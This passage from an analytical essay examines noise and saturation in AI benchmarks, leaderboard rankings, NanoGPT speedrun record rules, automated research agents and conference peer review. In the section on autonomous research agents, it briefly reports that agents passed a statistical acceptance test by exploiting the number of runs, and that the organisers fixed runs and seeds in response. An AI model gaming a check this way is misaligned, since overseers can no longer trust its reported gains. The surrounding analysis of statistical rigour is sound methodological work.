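| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
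| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

LiveCodeBench has high saturation on the index, even though its first and fifth models differ by a statistically significant 2.9 ordinary standard errors. This can happen on any test with more than about 116 questions. On a test as long as MMLU, even a gap of 6.5 standard errors would count as high saturation.

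Using n with the same categories doesn't work either. If five equally good models each took a separate test, luck alone would typically put the highest and lowest scores about 1.6 standard errors apart. The index would then be about 0.07, which Akhtar and colleagues call low saturation, even though the models are equally good. MATH500 is also classed as low, although its score gap is not statistically significant.

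Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18%) stay in the same category when n replaces √n in the formula. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. We can therefore put some trust in the finding that LiveBench is more crowded than Humanity's Last Exam, but the headline figure of 29 depends heavily on the formula.

Wider error bars are partly defensible, because the standard error with n leaves out errors from prompts, computing set-ups and wrong labels, which don't shrink as a test gets longer. But using √n doesn't estimate those errors, and a paired comparison would often give a smaller standard error than this formula.

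LiveBench is the clearest example of crowding in the table, since its index is at least 0.70 either way. Its leaders scored only about 79%, so by Akhtar and colleagues' definition it was probably stagnating rather than saturated. Its makers regularly replace questions to prevent contamination, but the leaders' scores were evidently still close together.

### Age, test size and private questions

Akhtar and colleagues also asked which kinds of benchmark saturate. They found high or very high saturation in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. The average saturation index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included many benchmark properties.

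The sample may understate the effect of age. It included only benchmarks that were in use and had recent results, so it probably omits old benchmarks that developers dropped after saturation.

Test size was the other consistent predictor, with longer tests showing lower saturation. Part of this result is built into the index, because its formula includes the number of questions. For the same scores, a test with 16 times as many questions has half the standard error under the √n rule, which lowers an index of 0.70 to 0.24. Longer tests do measure more precisely, but the regression isn't independent evidence of that.

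Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test questions, and conclude that secrecy doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the data would be consistent with a true saturation rate for private benchmarks anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The result is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but four benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy has no effect.

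Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and expert authorship is the most promising of the design features Akhtar and colleagues examined. But experts may just write harder questions, which would delay the bunching of scores near the maximum without making the test more precise.

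### Whether a lead holds across tasks

Many papers depend on ranking first. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six large AI conferences for "state of the art" and its variants. The phrase appeared in about 33% of abstracts in 2021 and 29% in 2025. The number of these abstracts still doubled, from about 2,900 to 6,000, because the conferences grew. The share in 2025 ranged from 20% at ACL, a language conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference. These are rough counts of claims, since an abstract can mention the state of the art without claiming to beat it, or claim a record in different words.

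Oh then examined what such a lead usually consists of. Many leaderboards rank models by their average score over several tasks or datasets, and a model can have the best average without being better at most of the tasks. Oh applied three tests to pairs of models, taking the one with the higher average as the leader:

- The effect size is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead from task to task. A lead fails at 0.2 or below.
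- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the leader does better. It fails at 60% or below.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks that someone would have to remove to cancel the lead, starting with the leader's best ones. It fails at 20% or below.

On each of ten public leaderboards, Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models, or the top 14 on leaderboards with fewer than 20. About 52% of the 1,702 pairs failed at least one test. The failure rate was between 39% and 46% on four leaderboards covering language models, speech recognition and models that read images, and higher on those for video generation, prediction from tabular data and forecasting. The ten leaderboards aren't independent, since three are parts of one project and two score the same forecasts in different ways. Changing the forecasting score from absolute errors to squared errors, which give more weight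 to a few very bad forecasts, raised the failure rate from 62% to 75%.

Failures were most common near the top. On HELM MMLU, a standardised evaluation of models on MMLU's 57 subjects, 53% of pairs among the top ten models failed at least one test, compared with 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60. The best model led the second by only 0.07 points. We would expect more failures near the top if the leaders' scores are closer together than those of the rest of the field.

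But all three tests look at how the lead varies from one task to another, so none of them measures noise directly. The lead can vary because the scores are noisy or because the models have different strengths. Two invented pairs of models on MMLU's 57 subjects show the problem. In the first pair, both models score about 85%, and a subject has about 250 questions, so chance typically moves the gap on one subject by about 2.3 points.

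| | Small but consistent lead, noisy scores | Uneven strengths, no noise |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 0.3 points better in every subject | 4 points better in 29 subjects, 3 points worse in 28 |
| Expected effect size | about 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Expected win rate | about 55% | 51% |
| Subjects to remove to cancel the lead | about 4 (7%) | 8 (14%) |

Both leads fail all three tests. With enough extra questions in each subject, the first lead would pass them all, because the better model is better in every subject. Extra questions would not change the second pair's result, because the choice between those models depends on which subjects the user cares about. Oh's failure rate combines both kinds of case, and the leaderboards' average scores don't show how common each is.

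Oh also ran a conventional signed-rank test for whether the differences across tasks favor one model more than chance would explain. On the forecasting leaderboard with squared errors, 65% of pairs differed significantly by this test, yet 75% failed at least one of Oh's three tests. At least 40% of pairs must therefore have done both, and for these pairs, unevenness across datasets is a better explanation than luck. On the speech recognition leaderboard, 54% of pairs passed all of Oh's tests, but only 9% differed significantly, partly because the leaderboard has just eight datasets, so a lead can pass Oh's tests and still be too uncertain to rely on.

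Adding tasks reduces the uncertainty in the average lead. Oh argues that more tasks would not help, because the failure rate on HELM MMLU was no lower with all 57 subjects (39%) than with seven (30%). But the three tests measure how much a lead varies between tasks, and adding similar tasks leaves that variation about the same, so the failure rate doesn't show whether more tasks would reduce noise.

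### When the test cases change

Medical-imaging competitions allow a more direct test of noise, because researchers can resample the test cases and see whether the winner changes. In many of these competitions, teams write programs that outline an organ or tumour in a scan, and the organisers score the outline against an expert's. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 150 competitions held up to 2016, comprising 549 tasks. The median task had only 20 test cases.

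For the outlining tasks of 2015, Maier-Hein and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of cases at random from the original ones, with replacement, and ranked the teams again. When they scored teams by the overlap between the two outlines, the most common measure, the original winner reliably kept first place in only 21% of tasks. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could win if the right single case was removed.

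These changes come from which test cases happened to be drawn, and more cases would reduce them. Changes that come from the choice of measure or expert would remain with any number of cases. One common measure uses the largest distance between the two outlines, so a single stray point can ruin a score. In one task, switching to a variant that ignores the most extreme 5% of distances moved the last-place team to first. Experts also differed in the outlines they drew. On the four tasks where this could be checked, replacing one expert's outlines with another's changed the ranking in 15% of comparisons for the overlap measure and 46% for the largest distance.

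Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, found a similar problem in eight Kaggle competitions. They compared the winner's lead over a model at the top-10% cutoff with how much scores changed between the public and hidden test data. In most of the competitions, the lead was no larger than those changes, so the last improvements that decided the prize may not have helped on new patients.

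A language-model benchmark can be just as sensitive to a few items. *FormInv* (2026) reports an audit of MathCheck, a benchmark that presents mathematics problems in several wordings. In 4 of its 129 groups of problems, the new wording had changed the meaning. Removing those four groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The faulty questions were not random error, but they too had a large effect on the ranking because the models around GPT-4o had nearly the same score.

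### When someone else measures every method

Papers usually compare a new method's scores with those of older methods, called baselines. A lead over a baseline can disappear when someone retests all the methods under equal conditions, but this doesn't always mean the lead was luck.

An early example comes from metric learning, in which a network learns to place similar images close together so that a photograph of a bird, for instance, can retrieve others of the same species. Papers over four years had claimed large gains, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that some of these papers had combined the new method with a stronger network than the older methods had used, and many had used test scores to choose settings. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and the same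 search for good settings, the improvement over the years was marginal at best.

Suppose a new method scores 70 and an older one has a published score of 62, but the older method would score 69 on the new method's network. Seven of the 8 points then come from the network. Repeating the original comparison with more seeds would only confirm the 8-point lead, because the two methods would still be using different networks. The last point may be real or noise, and telling which would take more runs with both methods on the same network.

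Noise favours the new method only when researchers select what to report, but a badly tuned baseline nearly always favours it, because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. A field can therefore accumulate large apparent gains from weak baselines even if every team measures its scores very precisely.

Both problems appeared in research on mathematical reasoning in language models. Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose repeated runs showed how much scores vary on a 30-problem test, also re-evaluated recently published models with the same software, hardware and settings. Many of these models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Most of the gains from this training were real but modest, far below the published claims, and they often failed to carry over to newer problems. Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which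 a model learns from worked solutions, held up better.

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) later checked the baselines in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported a score for the model before training that was well below what its developer or a standardised evaluation had found. In several cases the trained model did worse than the correctly measured original. The check isn't a fully independent replication, since Prabhu also worked on the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, but it shows that some of the missing gains came from understated baselines rather than lucky runs.

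### Why a stable ranking can have an unsettled top

Several studies find that rankings are very stable. *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (Paul, 2026) argues that a benchmark can rank methods correctly even if its scores are weak evidence of their ability outside the benchmark. Part of the evidence is that models from the same cohort kept nearly the same order on 264,761 paraphrased questions, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.9.

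Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, report the same total number of paraphrases, so the two results probably use the same data. They had GPT-4o mini reword the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, five times each, and tested 34 models. On average, the models changed their answers to 15% to 30% of questions when the wording changed, and most scored lower on the reworded questions. The order of the models hardly changed, with a tau above 0.9 on every benchmark.

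This is good evidence that benchmark rankings are not arbitrary throughout. If rewording could scramble a ranking, nobody could trust it to separate a strong model from a weak one. But the models in this study varied widely, with average accuracy ranging from 87% down to 24%, which is about what guessing gives on questions with four options. The standard deviation of these averages is about 22 points for all 34 models and only 1.4 points for the top five.

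Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, and only 45 of those are within the top ten. If the second ranking shuffles the top ten at random and leaves everything else in place, about half of the 45 pairs will be reversed, and tau will still be about 0.92. Tau can therefore exceed 0.9 even when the order of the top ten is pure chance.

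It doesn't show that the order was chance, either. By the arctangent formula for normally distributed scores, 2 points of noise in each score leaves about 97% of pairs in the right order if the spread is 22 points, but 69% if it is 1.4. So the same measurement can rank the whole field very well but its leaders poorly. The ImageNet re-test had this pattern too.

A recent leaderboard for AI agents that work with a partner is also stable. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranks 25 entries, and a separate set of tasks gave a similar order, with a tau of 0.87. In pairwise comparisons limited to tasks that both agents could solve alone, the higher-ranked agent won 294 of 300. Splitting the tasks in two gave a reliability of 0.98, which corresponds to a spread about seven times the noise. A tau of 0.87 still means that about 20 of the 300 pairs changed order.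 The top five entries form only ten pairs, so here too, a few reversals could greatly change the order at the top if they all fell there.

One has to compare two neighbours on a leaderboard directly to find out whether they really differ. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate, for each pair of agents, the probability that one is better than the other. A table sorted by estimated ability always puts one agent first, but the probability that it is better than the second may be barely above one half.

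More reliable measurement can't settle every dispute about first place, because the leader can also depend on which benchmarks are included. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models. When they left out MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that overlapped heavily with another benchmark in the average, tau between the old and new rankings was 0.946. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth.

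Sha and Zhao also gave the six benchmarks random weights 10,000 times. The leader changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. The right weights depend on what a user wants from a model, so rerunning the benchmarks would not reveal them.

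## The NanoGPT speedrun: small records near the noise floor

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants publish their code for the next contestant to improve. Because they compete on time, their gains don't have to shrink as scores approach 100%, as they do on an accuracy benchmark.

According to the contest's page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants race to train a model on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its loss on a fixed stretch of web text is 3.28 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) or lower. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 1 in 27. The first record was 45 minutes, set by Andrej Karpathy's reconstruction of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Contestants may change the model's design, the training algorithm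 and the low-level code, but not the training text or the test text.

### From minutes to seconds

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. The typical improvement became much smaller along the way:

| Records | Period | Time | Average saving per record | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | May to November 2024 | 45 to 7.2 minutes | 227 seconds | 17% |
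| 11 to 21 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 7.2 to 2.93 minutes | 26 seconds | 9% |
| 21 to 77 | January 2025 to March 2026 | 3.00 to 1.43 minutes | 1.7 seconds | 1.3% |

A 5% improvement saves 135 seconds on a 45-minute run but 4.5 seconds on a 90-second run, so savings in seconds shrink as runs get faster. The percentage savings have fallen too. The record time halved about every two months until January 2025, then took about 13 months to halve again.

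Record 21 has two listed times because the organisers changed the rules. They banned a compiler setting and began timing some previously untimed steps, which added 3.8 seconds to the same code's run time. That is more than twice the average improvement of the 56 records that followed.

Larger gains still occur. Record 12 cut the time by 30% after several smaller improvements. Yiping Wang (2026) reported in June that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the time by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

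### What a record has to show

The loss varies from one training run to the next, so a single run below 3.28 might be luck. Jordan's rules, as they stood in February 2025, require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean loss is no higher than 3.28. Code whose true mean is exactly 3.28 should therefore pass about once in a hundred attempts. A standard way to test this is to calculate

t = (3.28 − mean loss) / (s / √n),

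where n is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their losses. With eight runs, t has to be at least 3.0. If s is 0.0014 nats, the mean loss must then be about 0.0015 below the target. With about 45 runs, 0.0005 is enough.

Passing this test shows that the code reaches the target, but not that every change in the code helped. A contestant may even set a record without improving anything. To see how, we need to know how much shortening a training run raises the loss.

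The contributor djdumpling and two classmates at Yale measured this while working on a record in May 2026. They ran three versions of the code ten times each, on a machine with slightly newer processors than the official one:

| Version | Training steps | Time (seconds) | Mean loss | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Previous record, shortened | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
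| Shortened, with a new component | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

Cutting 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.00375 nats, or about 0.055 seconds and 0.000125 nats per step.

Suppose the current record passed with a mean loss of 3.2785 over eight runs. A rival removes eight steps, which raises the loss to about 3.2795, and then uses 45 runs to show that the mean is still below 3.28. The code is now 0.4 seconds faster, but it qualifies only because the rival tested it more. If the rival also added a useless component that took no extra time, the component might appear in the list of records as the source of the gain. The rules would still let the organisers reject such an entry at their discretion.

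### A record worth 0.6 seconds

djdumpling's new component changes the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. It subtracts the part of a layer's output that merely repeats information about the current token, and learns how much to subtract. A first version subtracted a fixed amount, and every run ended just above 3.28. The version that learned the amount added 36 adjustable numbers to a model with 124 million. It brought the official record down from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds.

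Comparing the two shortened versions shows that this gain was real. Both trained for 1,410 steps, but the one with the component had a loss 0.0045 nats lower, about ten times the standard error of the difference. The component also made each step slower, so it's fairer to compare versions that take the same time. If we use the first two rows to estimate the old code's loss at 79.85 seconds, the new code's loss is about 0.0020 nats lower, which is still more than four standard errors.

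djdumpling reports p ≈ 0.0014 for the improvement in loss over the previous record, but that figure matches the test against the 3.28 target. The old and new records differ in loss by only 0.0008 nats, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The new code was better because it reached about the same loss in less time.

djdumpling gives the noise as about 0.0014 nats for tests with eight runs. This is the standard deviation of single runs, and the mean of eight varies by only about 0.0005. At the exchange rate above, 0.0014 nats is worth about 0.6 seconds, the size of the whole record. A comparison of two versions with eight runs each has a standard error of about 0.3 seconds. It would therefore detect an improvement of this size only about half the time at the usual 5% level, and Lehr's rule asks for 16 runs of each version.

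The computer affects run time more than the random seed does. The previous record's code took 85.9 seconds on a rented machine with the official type of processor, about 4 seconds longer than its official time. Contestants can measure a 0.6-second gain only by timing both versions on the same machine.

The p-value also depends on which runs a contestant reports. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, note that speedrun contestants choose how many runs to make and which logs to post. If a contestant's code is exactly at the target and they test 100 separate batches, there is a 63% chance that at least one batch will pass at p < 0.01. There is some outside checking, since djdumpling thanks Jordan for validating the record.

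### Requiring a minimum gain

OpenAI's 2026 Parameter Golf contest gave contestants ten minutes on eight H100s to train a language model that fit, together with its code, into 16 million bytes. *record submissions*, a guide to the contest, set a stricter rule for new records, requiring contestants to beat the old record by at least 0.005 nats and to provide statistical evidence at p < 0.01.

If Parameter Golf's runs were as noisy as the speedrun's, its minimum gain of 0.005 nats would stop nearly all useless changes from passing by luck. Even with only one run each of the old and new code, a useless change would appear to gain that much in fewer than 1% of comparisons. With eight runs each, 0.005 nats is about seven standard errors. Parameter Golf's noise may have been different, since its models and scoring were not the same.

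A minimum gain also excludes small real improvements. On the speedrun, 0.005 nats corresponds to about 2.2 seconds, more than the average saving of records 22 to 77. djdumpling's component would have fallen short of the minimum, although it clearly worked. A contestant can combine several small improvements to reach the minimum, but then other people wait longer to build on them, and it is harder to tell which ones helped.

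### Agents that test thousands of changes

Automated research agents are AI systems that edit code, run it and keep the edits that seem to help. By March 2026, they shared credit with humans for four speedrun records. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. Jiang (2026) reports in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* that the top contributor to Parameter Golf was Aiden, an agent that Jiang's team had built.

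Agents make it easy to try many small changes, and each useless change they test is another chance to mistake luck for improvement. An agent that compares one run of the old code with one run of the new will keep about half of the useless changes, as a human researcher would. Zanolini and Le tried this on a small language model with a change that only renamed a variable, and the change passed 8 of 20 comparisons.

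Fewer useless changes pass if the check requires a minimum lead. If the noise is normally distributed, for example, about 16% of useless changes pass when the required lead is one standard deviation of the measured difference.

At that rate, an agent that tests 100 changes, of which 10 are real improvements, will keep about 14 of the 90 useless ones. Even if it keeps all 10 real improvements, more than half of the changes it keeps do nothing.

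The company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the training algorithm and its settings. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) gives this version's acceptance rule as

(3.28 − mean loss) × √n ≥ 0.004.

Single runs vary by about 0.0013 nats, so passing requires a mean loss about three standard errors below the target. Code whose true mean loss is exactly at the target passes about once in a thousand attempts.

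In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record. The 10,000 runs would make 1,250 batches of eight. If every batch tested code exactly at the target, we'd expect about 12 batches to pass by chance at the 1% level and one at the stricter level. The agents used many of their runs for quick screening, so the real number of formal tests was smaller.

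When the agents later removed components one at a time and readjusted some settings, the best result improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been making it worse. So code can set a record while containing harmful changes. The agents may have added some of these because of luck, but a component that helps when an agent adds it can also become harmful after other parts of the code change.

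For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), Prime Intellect ran 18 models in 153 sessions. Agents in earlier experiments had passed the statistical test by exploiting the number of runs, so the company fixed the number at eight and chose the seeds itself. With eight runs, the same rule requires a mean loss below 3.27859. The contest had accepted the starting code at 3,250 steps, but the code needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's test.

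Fixing the seeds stops an agent from picking lucky seeds, but any small edit to the code can change the result on those seeds. An agent that submits 100 useless variants, each exactly at the target, still has about a 10% chance that one will pass.

The agents handled noise very differently. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad run, or discarded small gains that didn't set a record on their own. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests on three seeds, and used eight only when it seemed worthwhile. In 42 of about 100 sessions, the agent discovered that the loss also varies between runs with the same seed, but much less than between seeds. It could then compare two versions on one seed and detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

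Pairing doesn't always reduce noise. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) describes agents that tried to speed up code for a new chip. They timed old and new code in pairs, but the random variation in the two timings was uncorrelated, so pairing removed no noise. A single test with 5 to 11 pairs would accept a useless change 7% to 9% of the time, and repeated tests raised that chance further, so the system also required a gain of at least 0.5%.

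Some doubtful changes make little difference to the result. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents on another small training task kept seven changes that together lowered the loss by 0.01707 bits per byte. The smallest contributed 0.00042, less than half the noise of 0.001 that the researchers measured, so it could easily be luck even though the agents confirmed it on a second seed. But it accounts for only 2.5% of the total improvement, while the largest change accounts for more than half.

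### How small gains add up

On average, each of the speedrun's 76 improvements up to March 2026 cut the time by 4.4%, which compounds to a 31-fold speedup. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with rough estimates of the time each saved. None saved more than 4 seconds and three saved only half a second, but together they saved about 28 seconds.

We can trust the total speedup more than the individual gains. If we added up separate measurements of each accepted change, the winner's curse would inflate the sum. In one of Zanolini and Le's simulations, the measured gains added up to more than twice the true progress. But speedrun contestants test every record against the same fixed target. If code with a true mean loss of 3.281 passes by luck, the next contestant has to make up the missing 0.001 nats, so only the luck in the latest record affects the total.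 A shortfall of 0.001 nats corresponds to about 0.4 seconds out of 86.

In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that differences in batting skill explain only about 0.3% of the variance in whether a baseball player gets a hit on a single attempt. Skill affects every attempt, while luck tends to cancel out, so the same spread of skill would explain about 60% of the variance in batting averages over 500 attempts. Similarly, a small real improvement to training code has an effect every time someone uses the code, unless later changes undo it.

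Some of the later records also came from new ideas rather than minor adjustments. One analyst, with help from an AI coding agent, sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an idea invented for the speedrun, but about a third of the later ones did. Contestants at first caught up with published research, then had to invent more once they had used the obvious published ideas. The invented ideas account for roughly a third of the later speedup, so on average they helped about as much as the other late improvements. The list of records leaves out failed attempts, so we can't tell from it how many new ideas contestants had to try.

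The one early invention was Muon, a training algorithm that cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. It was later used to train the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Jordan also tested whether the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models by applying the October 2024 code to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model matched GPT-2 of the same size on HellaSwag and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The code therefore cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, a smaller gain than on the small model, where it was more than three times as fast as the original. Jordan expects some of the speedrun's other methods to stop working at larger sizes.

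## How reviewers and researchers respond when papers are hard to tell apart

Anyone can check a speedrun record by rerunning the code in a few minutes, but a reviewer might have to repeat months of work to check a conference paper, and usually judges it from the text instead. A model by You and colleagues describes what happens when reviewers check some claims properly and judge the rest by proxies.

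### A model of partial checking

Each submitted paper has a scientific value T, which nobody observes directly. With probability q, the reviewers obtain decisive evidence about the paper and score it at its true value. Otherwise they make a proxy judgment, T + Δ, where the error Δ averages zero across papers and is independent of T. You and colleagues write the score as

S = qT + (1 − q)(T + Δ) = T + (1 − q)Δ.

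They call the correlation between S and T truth-coupling, or ρ. Because Δ is independent of T, the covariance of score and value is just Var(T), while the variance of the score is Var(T) + (1 − q)² Var(Δ). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r),

where r is the noise-to-signal ratio. If q is one half, ρ is 0.89 when r is 1, 0.71 when r is 4, and 0.45 when r is 16. Each of these fourfold rises in r is what we would see if the spread of true value halved and the error stayed the same. To keep ρ at 0.9, the venue would need a q of about 0.52, 0.76 and 0.88 respectively.

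How much reviewers can check depends on their workload. You and colleagues define verification pressure as

Λ = R × C / B,

where R is the number of claims a venue receives in a given time, C is the cost of getting decisive evidence about one claim, and B is the reviewers' capacity for such work. If Λ is 1 or less, reviewers check everything. Otherwise q = 1/Λ. For example, if 10,000 papers each make one claim that takes 20 hours to check, and reviewers have 50,000 hours, Λ is 4 and they can check a quarter of the papers.

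C is the effort needed for a check, divided by a number between 0 and 1 for how decisive the evidence is. A mathematical proof may take months to check but settles the matter. A simulation may take an afternoon but settle very little if the simulator is unrealistic, so its C can be higher than the proof's.

### Where the model is too optimistic

The equation for S doesn't match the assumption behind it. It describes a venue where every score is a blend of a check and a proxy judgment. With q at one half, every paper keeps half its error, and halving an error cuts its variance to a quarter. But You and colleagues assume that reviewers either check a paper or don't. If they check a random half of the papers, those have no error and the others have all of it, so the error variance only halves. The factor (1 − q)² should then be (1 − q), which makes truth-coupling weaker:

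| r | ρ with q = 0.5, published formula | ρ with q = 0.5, random checks | q needed for ρ = 0.9, published formula | q needed for ρ = 0.9, random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The correction strengthens their argument that saturated fields need more checking, but it also increases the resources that checking would require. Assuming that checks are random may be too pessimistic, though. You and colleagues acknowledge that real committees choose where to focus, and a committee that concentrated on papers near the acceptance line would get more from each check.

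The model also treats a check as revealing T exactly, so a venue that checks every paper has a ρ of 1 however similar the papers are. On a crowded benchmark, though, a check is another noisy measurement. Suppose a paper's value is its method's true performance, the spread in true performance across methods is half a point, and reviewers run every method four times, which reduces the noise from 1 point to half a point. The checks then have a noise-to-signal ratio of 1, and ρ is only 0.71 even though reviewers have checked every paper. Reaching 0.9 would take about 17 runs per method, or about 68 if the spread were a quarter of a point.

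Automated checks make mistakes too. *FactReview* (2026) describes an AI system that compares a paper's claims with the literature and runs the available code. The system saved reviewers time but classified only 79.2% of claims correctly across 300 papers.

Noisy checks also make r harder to measure. You et al. suggest rerunning published experiments, then estimating Var(T) from the variance of the rerun gains and Var(Δ) from the variance of the differences between published and rerun gains. Noise in the reruns inflates both estimates. If the true spread is half a point, the published gains have 1 point of error and the reruns have half a point, this method gives an r of 2.5 instead of the correct 4. The method understates r most on benchmarks where true differences are smallest.

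### Why researchers might turn to proxies

You and colleagues use a separate model for how authors respond. A researcher puts a share e of their effort into work that would survive careful checking. The rest goes into making the paper look good on cheap signals, for example by tuning for a slightly higher benchmark score or polishing the presentation. The researcher chooses e to maximise

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

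where f is the reward for real work, which rises with diminishing returns, and γ is the return on proxy work when nobody checks. The best choice is where a little more real work pays as much as a little more proxy work, so that f′(e) = (1 − q)γ. If

(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0),

proxy work pays at least as well from the very first hour, and the best choice is to do no real work at all.

As an invented example, let f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 2.5, so f′(0) = 2. If reviewers check 80% of papers, the researcher puts 75% of their effort into real work. That share falls to 37.5% if reviewers check half, and to zero if they check 20%.

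The condition doesn't contain r. You and colleagues take this as a warning that a respected venue may have accurate scores today while its authors already have good reason to stop doing real work. But it also means that saturation alone doesn't change how researchers divide their effort in this model, even if the true differences between papers halve. You and colleagues fill this gap with a verbal argument that small, fragile gains can win selection if they look like progress.

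Saturation matters only if something else changes too, such as the reward for real improvement. If readers reward a gain according to its size, f shrinks along with the gains. In our example, halving f reduces f′(0) to 1. A researcher whose reviewers check half the papers would then cut real work from 37.5% to zero.

Noise can reduce the reward for a real improvement even if reviewers only care whether a new method beats the old one. Suppose each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the researcher measures each method once. A 2-point improvement then beats the old method 92% of the time, and a half-point improvement 64% of the time. A useless change wins 50% of the time, but if the researcher runs it twice and reports the better score, it wins 67% of the time, slightly more often than the half-point improvement does with one run.

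The other candidate is q. You et al. treat the resources needed for a check as independent of how close the papers are, but by Lehr's rule, halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. If reruns take up most of those resources, verification pressure also rises fourfold. A venue that could previously check 80% of its papers could then check only 20%, and in our example real work would fall from 75% of effort to zero.

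Both additions are plausible, but neither is part of the theorem. The collapse of real effort to zero also depends on the shape of f. If the first hours of real work were worth far more than later ones, real effort would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

The two models are not fully consistent either. The formula for ρ requires proxy error to be independent of true value, but in the effort model, working on proxies takes time from real work. If researchers differ in how they divide their effort, those who do more proxy work will tend to have larger Δ and lower T. With no checks, an r of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 between T and Δ, truth-coupling is 0.50, compared with 0.71 if T and Δ are independent.

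You and colleagues also argue that incentive collapse is inevitable if the number of claims and the ease of imitating good work grow exponentially while checking capacity stays fixed. That follows from their assumptions, which also hold the reward for real work fixed. But AI tools that make papers easier to polish may also make experiments and checks easier to run, and the outcome depends on which effect grows faster. In an appendix, they let proxy error grow too, by assuming that pressure leads researchers to make exponentially more attempts and report the best one. The typical selected gain then grows exponentially, but they chose the exponential for illustration, without data to support it.

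### What duplicate committees found

Two experiments at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014, the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. They revisit the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted, though with so few papers, the true share could be from about 38% to 62%.

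Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger repeat of the experiment in 2021, with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted the same share at random. Again, about half of the accepted list would have changed with new reviewers. Annual submissions had grown more than fivefold since the first experiment, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that decisions had become noisier.

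Many of the disagreements were about papers near the acceptance line. The organisers later showed area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, how the other committee had judged the same paper. In 48% of responses, the area chairs said that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. More checking would help with such errors, but it can't separate papers that are equally good.

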